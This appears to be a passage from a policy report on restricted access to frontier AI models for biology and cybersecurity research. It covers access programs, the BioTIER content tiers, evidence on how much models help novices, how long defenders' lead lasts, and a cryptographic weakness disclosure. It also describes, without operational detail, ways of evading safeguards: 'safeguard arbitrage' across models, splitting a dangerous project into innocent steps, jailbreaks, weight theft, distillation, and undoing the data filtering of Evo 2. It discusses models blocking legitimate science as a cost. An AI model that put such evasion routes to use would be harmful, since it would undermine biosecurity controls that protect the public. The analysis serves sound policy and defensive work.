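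Anthropic now invites life-science researchers to apply for access (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The program also covers some Opus and Sonnet models, and the 30-day retention rule applies to Mythos users by default. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so an approved biologist gets fewer restrictions rather than a more capable system.

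In its August explanation, Anthropic divides biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use and benign ones. The classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that are probably benign. The program presumably allows much of the dual-use category and the margin. Anthropic does not say in its announcements exactly where the new boundary lies, so it is hard for scientists to judge whether applying is worthwhile.

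### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer

OpenAI offers biology researchers several routes to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organizations that want to use the company's general models. OpenAI directs those that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. Institutions approved for this program may get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks content associated with weaponization or other acute risks, applies its usage policies, and monitors for abuse.

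When GPT-Rosalind launched in April, only qualified US businesses could apply to use it. Since September, eligible organizations anywhere have been able to apply. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, on six of 11 kinds of research task. On the other five, a laboratory might have lost little by using GPT-5.4 instead, if that model's safeguards allowed the work.

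| Program | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations with a legitimate biology purpose | General models for the work described in the application |
| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations worldwide | A specialist model for life-science research |
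| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools, worldwide | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and help with launching their products |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers and biomedical organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser research safeguards |

Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to this report's definition of differential access, because OpenAI chooses projects for their defensive value. The other programs also serve ordinary drug discovery, so they could succeed commercially without making anyone safer from an outbreak.

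Google DeepMind assesses its general models against a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fell below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier alert threshold, and the company deployed both models with precautionary safeguards.

Google DeepMind also develops specialist tools such as AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. Chan and colleagues report that its proteins attached to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. A tool like this needs different controls from a chatbot. A classifier can check a chatbot user's questions for signs of danger, but a protein design request may contain little besides the target. The operator would have to rely more on vetting users and checking the targets and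 finished designs.

### Checking institutions and projects

A security firm can support its application with a professional certificate or public credit for finding a flaw. Biology programs rely more on the applicant's institution. On its form for general models, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The research purpose must also match the institution's mission. A cancer center that wants help with tumor genetics would easily meet this requirement, while a marketing company would have to explain why it wanted the same help.

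The form also ties approval to the activities described in the application. These activities can include vaccine development, public health work, teaching under institutional supervision and biosafety research. The developer can then compare later use with the application, and has a reason to investigate if a laboratory approved for diagnostic tests starts asking how to change a pathogen. But research often changes direction for good reasons, and OpenAI makes customers responsible for reporting material changes. A slow review of each change would discourage scientists from following up unexpected results.

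An institution vouches for its staff, so the developer needs to know how well the institution supervises them. In its terms, OpenAI asks for channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk such as regular access reviews, and a named person to oversee use of the program. The institution must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

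OpenAI also considers biosafety controls before granting special access. In the United States, an institution's biosafety committee is an obvious source of evidence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) requires institutions it supports to register such a committee if they do research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. These institutions must also report significant accidents, some immediately. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending oversight to research on other biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Under the draft, institutions would need NIH's approval of a written assurance every four years and would have to keep a current list of committee members on their websites, where an AI company could easily check it.

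A committee's approval is weak evidence of good intentions, because the committee mainly checks whether people can do the work safely. NIH's rules are a condition of its funding, so they do not automatically cover a private company that takes no NIH money. The draft concerns laboratory research, and a team that designs proteins only on computers might have no committee to consult.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* draws attention to "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies that handle dangerous materials at the margins of normal oversight. Their intentions may be harmless, but AI could let more of them attempt ambitious experiments. Requiring applicants to belong to a recognized institution excludes many of these actors, but it also excludes capable scientists in countries that have few such institutions and might most need outbreak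 research. A developer could admit some of these scientists through a partner that already supervises laboratory work, though they would then need both the partner's and the developer's agreement.

### BioTIER's three sets

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, propose a system called BioTIER. They think most safeguards are either too loose or too strict, with some models freely giving out high-risk information and others refusing to help with harmless science. BioTIER divides biological content into three sets according to who should have access to it.

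| Set | Content | Who should get it | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very small part of biology with the greatest potential for mass harm | Almost nobody; a few biosecurity evaluators after extra vetting | 249 |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Detailed research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists | 149 |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, and general or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone | 144 |

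For the first set, they recommend removing the information from training data and having models refuse requests for it. The exception for evaluators lets them test what information a model retains after these measures. The third set includes questions that sound alarming but have safe answers, because a model that refuses every question naming a disease would be useless to a medical student.

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of expert review. The prompts vary in tone, length and how skilled the writer seems, so a model cannot do well just by looking for dangerous words. They also have labels, including one for pathogens and toxins that governments regulate. A developer could use these labels to set stricter rules for particular subjects.

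BioTIER lets developers restrict models more precisely than by blocking a whole field. Anthropic's general restrictions also block ordinary drug development, so they appear to cover much more than BioTIER's first two sets. If developers all used the same boundary, it would also be harder for attackers to piece together an answer from several models with different rules, a tactic Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage."

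The benchmark tests direct questions, so it may miss a dangerous project that a user divides into many innocent steps. It also does not verify users. For the middle set to work, a developer still has to decide which scientists to admit and whether their approval covers every subject in the set. The number of prompts in each set does not measure how much of biology is dangerous. The most restricted set contains 46% of the prompts, although Marshall and colleagues think it covers a minute proportion of biomedical knowledge.

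### How much models help novices

The case for restriction depends partly on whether AI lets people without training do dangerous work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks that represented parts of working with viruses. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

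The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Marshall and colleagues point out that so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial had limited power to detect a difference. It also did not test trained biologists or organized groups. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training to benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers. The models in the trial were also at least a year older than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict.

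AI made a much bigger difference in a separate 2026 study of computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The ratio alone does not show how competent they became, because it would be the same if accuracy rose from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%. The tasks also included no physical experiments, which the novices in the trial had struggled with.

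Models can do even better on specialist knowledge. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while virologists correctly answered 22.1% of questions within their own specialties. This is strong evidence that models can advise on laboratory work, but much weaker evidence that someone who receives the advice can carry it out.

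Some researchers think the trial's results are too reassuring. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that the need for hands-on skill is overstated and that current models can accurately guide users through advanced work with a dangerous virus. Automation could also reduce the need for skill. In three experiments, an AI model wrote instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly. An attacker would still need the robot, the materials and a way to notice errors.

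The developers' own tests of newer models give more cause for concern. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic went further in August 2026, saying that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. It found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in its policy.

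Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with expert attempts to misuse it, automated evaluations and a planning exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. None of these methods measures whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Repeating the 153-person trial with a current model would be much more informative, especially if it added a group with basic training. Until then, developers have good evidence that AI improves the planning of biological work but little evidence about how much this helps in the laboratory. Given the possible harm, this evidence is enough to justify restricting BioTIER's first set, but it is a weaker argument for blocking most of professional biology.

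### How often safeguards block legitimate science

Anthropic says its August update reduced biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. The company later specified that the improvement applied to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so it did little for professional virologists, whose questions the classifier still treated as dual-use. The 85% figure also does not measure how many of the remaining handovers are mistakes.

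The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported that users had seen harmless requests trip the safeguards and some sessions stop in the middle of a task. These reports don't establish how often this happens. Anthropic warns that the checks also cover a user's files, search results and stored memories, so a journal article that the model found could trigger a block even if the scientist's question was harmless.

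Two of Anthropic's test results give some idea of how much such blocks hinder research. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference is small, but an average is a poor guide to the effect on users who work on virology every day. In protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. Scientists may therefore lose more from the safeguards on the models they can use than from lacking access to the strongest one.

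Anthropic has tried to reduce this burden in other ways. Its *Expanding support for scientists* offered up to $50,000 in credits per project, but in August it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models. Its *Rare disease research grants* allowed exemptions for projects that might trigger the biology classifiers. That was a sensible temporary measure, because a grant application already describes the project that Anthropic would have to check.

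Outside measurements could show how well safeguards separate dangerous requests from ordinary science. Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker that measures both refusals of BioTIER's restricted questions and answers to its open ones, so a model that refused everything would score very badly on the open questions. Because the tracker tests what general users can get, developers would need to run the same prompts on approved accounts to learn whether their access programs help scientists.

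### What is already openly available

Restrictions on Claude or GPT-Rosalind do not cover the specialist tools that anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of 57 of the most advanced tools, which the survey examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Tools with more potential for misuse were no less accessible than the rest.

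This weakens the case for restricting a general model that only repeats what an open tool can do. But the survey measured availability, and a tool that a specialist can download may be useless to a novice who cannot install it or interpret its results. A general model could help the novice by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the output, so developers should test their models both alone and with such tools attached. The 57 tools were also selected for being advanced, so the percentages may not hold for all 1,107.

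Some developers of open tools leave dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on data about such viruses. The result was modest, but it shows that someone with the model and the missing data can partly undo the filtering. According to Axios, an international group of over 100 researchers wants stricter limits on which sensitive biological data developers can use for training. Such limits would work best for data that is not yet public.

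Screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous design whether it came from an open tool or a restricted model, if the order goes through a supplier that screens and the system recognizes the danger. Chan and colleagues note that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so screening would have to cover those machines too.

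## How long the lead lasts and when to widen access

For Claude Mythos Preview, the lead time (defenders' head start over attackers) began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave the model to Project Glasswing's first members. It began later for those Anthropic admitted afterwards, so two members can have very different leads over the same attackers.

### How a lead ends

Any of five events can end a lead.

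- A rival developer builds an equal model. The lead survives if the rival also restricts its model or has safeguards that attackers cannot get around.
- Someone releases an equally good open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.
- A competitor copies the model through its outputs, a method called distillation. The competitor sends the model a huge number of requests and trains its own model on the answers.
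- Someone steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) or gets into an account that can use it.
- The developer releases the model to everyone.

Theft is the hardest of these to put a date on, because the developer may not know it has happened. The forum group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly had it from the first day, so Glasswing's members had no lead over that group. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, expect foreign governments or criminals to try to steal models, distill them and gain unauthorized access.

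Distillation is also "profoundly difficult to stop" (Ee and Kraprayoon). US developers strengthened their defenses against it in 2026, but the Chinese company Moonshot still released a much better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the commentator She Zongming takes this as evidence that Chinese progress does not depend on copying. This is not conclusive, because Moonshot could have collected useful outputs before US developers strengthened their defenses. But if She Zongming is right, blocking distillation would lengthen a lead only a little.

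The lead can also end at different times for different attackers. A government may steal a model or use an unreleased one from a company in its own country. A small criminal gang probably has to wait for an open-weight model or find a way around a public model's safeguards. A bank that mainly worries about fraud may therefore have longer to prepare than a defense ministry.

### Estimates of the lead

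Published estimates range from about three months to a year. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Several other estimates concern Chinese or open-weight models, including a figure from Mozilla reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The most recent is from December, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had set earlier.

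| Source | Date | What it estimates | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2, 2026 | When many other companies will have Mythos-class models | 6 to 12 months from then | A long-term trend, with no method given |
| Ee and Kraprayoon | June 8, 2026 | Lag of open-weight models | About 8 months | "Past trends" |
| Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt | Undated, after GPT-5.5's release | Lag of Chinese models | 3 to 7 months | Not stated |
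| Tom's Hardware | Undated | Lag of Chinese open-weight models | 4 months | A Mozilla report |
| She Zongming | October 26, 2026 | Lag after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July | About 4 months, down from over a year | Not stated |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Time to match an earlier score |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Lag of Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | Time to match an earlier score |

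These figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted from June, so its range equals about 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's figure covers Chinese models in general, including ones that nobody can download. Raschka's method is the clearest, but it measures general ability, and a model can be good at programming or writing without being equally good at hacking.

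The choice of test also affects the measured gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the best models all score near the maximum on an old test, they look equal even if one is far ahead on harder work.

### What happened after April

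OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt considered it close to Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks, which would mean Anthropic's lead over its main rival was very short. On Epoch AI's index, the two models are roughly four or five months of progress apart in exploit writing, which suggests a longer lead. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its release did not give every attacker the model's full abilities.

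Open-weight models caught up quickly in general ability. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts in July thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States "within 'weeks'". Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index of general ability. That placed it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, with 53 points, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58.

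Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights from November 4, almost seven months after Glasswing began. This timing fits the estimate of three to seven months and is slightly earlier than the estimate of eight. The release does not prove that attackers now have an equal of Mythos Preview, whose clearest strength was writing exploits, but Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to be good at related work. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists software security among its strengths, and the model scored 65.7 on a difficult test of programming agents, just behind Opus 5.5's 66.4.

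By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had presumably grown because US companies released stronger models in November. But the wider gap does not restore the lead that defenders got in April, because an attacker does not need December's best model to do what Mythos Preview could do in April.

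A program's advertised lead is the lead of its earliest members. If an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview appeared on December 7, eight months after Glasswing began, the first members would have had the full eight months. The organizations that Anthropic announced in June would have had six at most, and a researcher admitted when the Cyber Verification Program opened its three tiers in October would have had two.

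### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Her argument starts from the observation that training the best model gets more expensive over time, but once a model has reached a certain level, matching it gets much cheaper. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

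Governments can track the few clusters that train the best models. Permanently preventing the spread of a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. The controls become both more invasive and less effective.

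Toner therefore proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to prepare. Society can lengthen it by delaying the spread of a capability, as access programs do, or by forecasting the capability earlier. Forecasting does not require withholding anything, and it lets people start preparing before any defender has the model, so the buffer can be longer than the defenders' lead time.

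Much of the preparation does not involve AI. Toner's examples include teaching infrastructure operators about new threats, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

Other researchers also prefer preparation to long-term restriction. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more developers build advanced systems, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. They want society to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defenses across society. Toner agrees with much of this but still supports short delays that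 give people time to prepare.

Ee and Kraprayoon add that buffers delay useful products, make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims and divide organizations into those with access and those without. A buffer can also hide a lack of preparation. China kept COVID-19 under control for two years, but its vaccines were less effective than Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, many people died. Limits on AI could similarly leave defenders unprepared if nobody repairs the systems in the meantime.

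Toner admits that a buffer might be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. The buffer could also end without a new model if someone finds a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking. AISLE's work on the systems around small models suggests that this could realistically happen.

### Whether the lead is long enough

A lead fully protects users from a particular flaw only if defenders complete the repair before it ends:

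*lead time > time to find + time to fix + time to install*

Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw, maintainers take three months to write and test a patch, and owners take six months to install it. The whole repair takes ten months, so an eight-month lead would end two months before it is finished.

The lead would still do some good. Installation starts after four months, so if owners install the patch at a steady rate, two-thirds of the machines would have it when attackers catch up, leaving a third exposed.

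The result depends heavily on the kind of system. The table adds two more hypothetical cases.

| System | Find | Fix | Install | Total | Compared with an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 month | 1 month | 0.5 months | 2.5 months | 5.5 months to spare |
| Office computers | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months | 2 months short |
| Control equipment in a factory | 1 month | 6 months | 24 months | 31 months | 23 months short |

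Even if a better model found every flaw in the office computers on the first day, fixing the flaws and installing the fixes would take nine months, which is longer than the lead. Halving the installation time would reduce the total to seven months, which is within the lead.

Defenders also find flaws throughout the lead, and they have less time to fix the ones they find later. The browser's maker needs 1.5 months to fix a flaw and install the patch, so it can protect every user from any flaw it finds in the first 6.5 months of the lead.

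### Whether defenders can keep an advantage

Anthropic hopes Glasswing will help bring about "a permanent advantage for defenders." The main argument is that old code contains a finite number of flaws, and each patch that everyone installs removes one for good. Developers can also check new code before they release it, which many of Glasswing's partners already do with Mythos Preview. Models could help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

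Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. In their simplest model, a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

*A × (N − D) / N*

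With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two sides that each find a few flaws rarely find the same ones. Later the extra effort helps the defender, who eventually finds nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can break through, but a large enough one can cover the whole border.

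Early access lets defenders find more flaws before attackers start. If both sides find 50 flaws, attackers can use 25. If defenders find 90 before attackers find 50, attackers can use only five.

However, the model assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as a defender finds it. If defenders find 90 flaws but repair only one in eight, an attacker who finds 50 can use about 44. One in eight is about the share of Glasswing's open-source reports that had a known patch by November. For an access program, *D* should be the number of flaws that defenders have repaired.

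Another assumption in the model is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If similar AI tools tend to find the same flaws, as AISLE and Anthropic did in OpenSSL, defenders do better than in the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous, but they thought defenders would clearly win if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appeared.

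There are three main reasons to doubt that this will happen everywhere. First, stronger models find more flaws, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests, so next year's models may find many flaws in code that looks clean today. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, they would double two and a half times during a ten-month repair. Defenders would need early access to each new model to keep their advantage.

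Many old devices also never get patches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left organizations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organizations with weak security, points out that more investment can favor defense only if companies invest. Hardware is even harder to fix. Ee and Kraprayoon note that processors with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws can stay in use for decades, so they propose giving hardware makers early access to develop workarounds for such flaws.

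Finally, programmers keep writing new code, so checks before release have to catch flaws about as fast as programmers introduce them, including in small projects with nobody to run the checks.

Some people argue that defenders can stay safe by always having a better model than attackers, and Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two situations in which it fails. If progress slows near a ceiling, attackers catch up and the defenders' model is no longer much better than theirs. Some capabilities also favor attack so strongly that a better model does not help enough. For instance, a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker model.

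A lasting advantage for defenders is most plausible in software such as browsers, whose makers can check every release and update users' copies automatically. For equipment that nobody updates, access to a better model probably brings only a temporary benefit, such as time to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

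This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that should be too hard to solve in practice. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a vendor cannot fix them by correcting a mistake in its code, and owners have to replace the affected algorithms. Post-quantum cryptography is already available as a replacement. It runs on ordinary phones and computers and should also resist attacks by quantum computers. According to the companies, the new US standards do not share the weaknesses.

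Finding the problem and developing the fix are thus largely done, but installing the fix takes years. The NCSC called for urgent action in line with its existing timelines, under which organizations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. If another country's researchers found the same weaknesses in eight months, systems that switched at that deadline would be exposed for more than three years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, which would be early enough in this example.

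Nobody outside a small group can say how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too, but both used models that are not publicly available. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

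Even a quick switch to new encryption may come too late for some information. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). New algorithms protect messages sent after the switch but not those already recorded. Organizations whose secrets must last for decades therefore have the strongest reason to switch first.

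It is also unclear how serious the weaknesses are. Before the companies made their statement, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, suggested three possible explanations: a faster attack for ordinary computers, a faster attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. He thought an attack that was practical on ordinary computers would be fairly serious. The companies later described weaknesses in the mathematics, which makes the error-correction explanation unlikely but does not show whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

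Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, confirmed that the encryption discovery was new and valid, but he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and many people will get it through automatic updates.

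The secrecy made it hard to warn everyone else. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for a faster switch to those same standards because of other, undisclosed discoveries. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

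Project Glasswing could send the details of a flaw privately to the people who maintained the software. With cryptography, huge numbers of organizations have to act, so the warning has to be public. But adversaries will learn from it that there is something to find and that AI can find it, which gives them a reason to start looking. Withholding the methods makes their search take longer.

Owners can prepare for the next such discovery by making algorithms easier to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of national security systems to build this ability ahead of a January 1 deadline, and warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Buyers who avoid such equipment will be able to install future fixes faster, an improvement that access programs cannot make for them.

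### Rules for widening access

A developer could widen access on a set date, after defenders have fixed a certain share of flaws, when a rival releases a comparable model, or when its own safeguards are good enough.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | The date may be much too early or too late |
| Share of flaws fixed | Access depends on actual protection | More searching can lower the share |
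| A rival's arrival | Restrictions end when they stop working | New defenders start no earlier than attackers |
| Better safeguards | The public can use the model with less risk | Tests may miss a way around the safeguards |

A fixed date for widening access is the easiest rule for outsiders to check. It gives vendors a deadline and prevents the developer from extending a temporary restriction indefinitely. But estimates of the lead differ by a factor of about four, so the developer could easily choose the wrong date. The developer could reduce that risk by publishing a provisional date and explaining any change.

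Counting repairs is the most direct way to measure whether defenders are ready. But requiring a set percentage of reported flaws to be patched would work badly, because the percentage would fall as defenders reported thousands of new ones. Only about one in eight open-source reports has led to a patch, so even a 50% threshold would keep Mythos Preview restricted for a long time. Volunteers who could not keep up with repairs would delay access for every other defender. It would be better to track a fixed group of flaws, such as the serious ones that members reported in the first three months, and to measure how many machines have the patches.

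When attackers can download an equal model, continuing to restrict access mostly burdens defenders. The developer then has a good reason to remove the remaining limits, but it should start helping new defenders before then. The developer also has to decide which rival models are comparable to its own. The release of GPT-5.5 alone was not a good reason to open Mythos Preview to everyone, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was weaker at writing exploits. An outside evaluator should make the comparison, since the developer may want an excuse to sell its model.

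Anthropic has mainly followed the safeguards rule. On June 2 it wrote that general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it launched Fable 5, relying on deliberately strict classifiers. This may have been a sensible compromise, but outsiders could not have predicted the launch from the condition Anthropic had stated. The rule would be clearer if Anthropic published a test, such as whether outside experts fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours.

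These rules apply to different decisions, so a developer can combine them. To decide when to admit more defenders, it can take the date when it expects attackers to catch up and subtract the time the next group needs. If it expects an eight-month lead, a company that needs 2.5 months to protect its users should have access within the first 5.5 months. A group that needs ten months should be among the first members, and will still need other protection. Because the lead may be shorter than expected, the developer should plan around the low estimates.

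For general release, the developer can rely on tested safeguards and loosen them one task at a time as open-weight models can do the same work. It should require much stronger evidence before publishing the weights, because it could not tighten the safeguards afterwards.

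## Who controls the gatekeepers

A company that runs an access program decides which defenders get the best tools. Axios wrote in June 2026 that this was creating "a new power center in cybersecurity." Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on which models they can use.

### The developers' powers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which security firms, banks and governments get their most capable models, and they set the price. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so many defenders can afford it only with a discount. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. Credits help defenders who could not otherwise pay, but a security team that builds its procedures around one company's free product may find it hard to leave when the credits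 run out.

Developers can also see much of their members' work. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos conversations for 30 days by default. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero-retention use of its more permissive models, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform. The records help catch misuse, but they could reveal how a security vendor works, and both developers sell security products of their own. Finally, a developer can withdraw access. A vendor whose product depends on Mythos could lose much of its business if Anthropic decided the vendor had broken the rules.

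Some effects of these powers are well documented. Organizations spent months lobbying Anthropic for access, and regulators outside the United States could not examine a model that they were warning banks about. Other effects are still only predictions or worries. In June, Axios suggested watching whether members would build products that firms without access could not match. A developer might also copy its customers' methods or punish a critic by cutting off access.

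### Banks and regulators without access

The most specific complaints came from European finance. In an April interview, Michael Theurer, the chief bank supervisor at Germany's central bank, said that German banks were well aware of the threat but could not test which of their vulnerabilities Mythos would find (Canepa, 2026, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). He wanted European governments to ask Anthropic or Washington for access, and warned that companies without it might come to depend on help from the state. The central bank's president, Joachim Nagel, also called for wider access (teiss, *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

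ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that the European Central Bank can demand repair plans and simulated attacks from the banks it oversees, but it cannot give them access to Mythos because Anthropic decides who may use the model. The European Parliament also had trouble questioning Anthropic, which did not attend a May 6 session about Mythos and cited the short notice of the invitation, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

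These complaints show that banks were excluded, but not that any bank was broken into as a result. European banks also benefited when Glasswing's members repaired widely used operating systems and browsers. Their clearest loss was the chance to examine their own software, which no outside vendor would do for them.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

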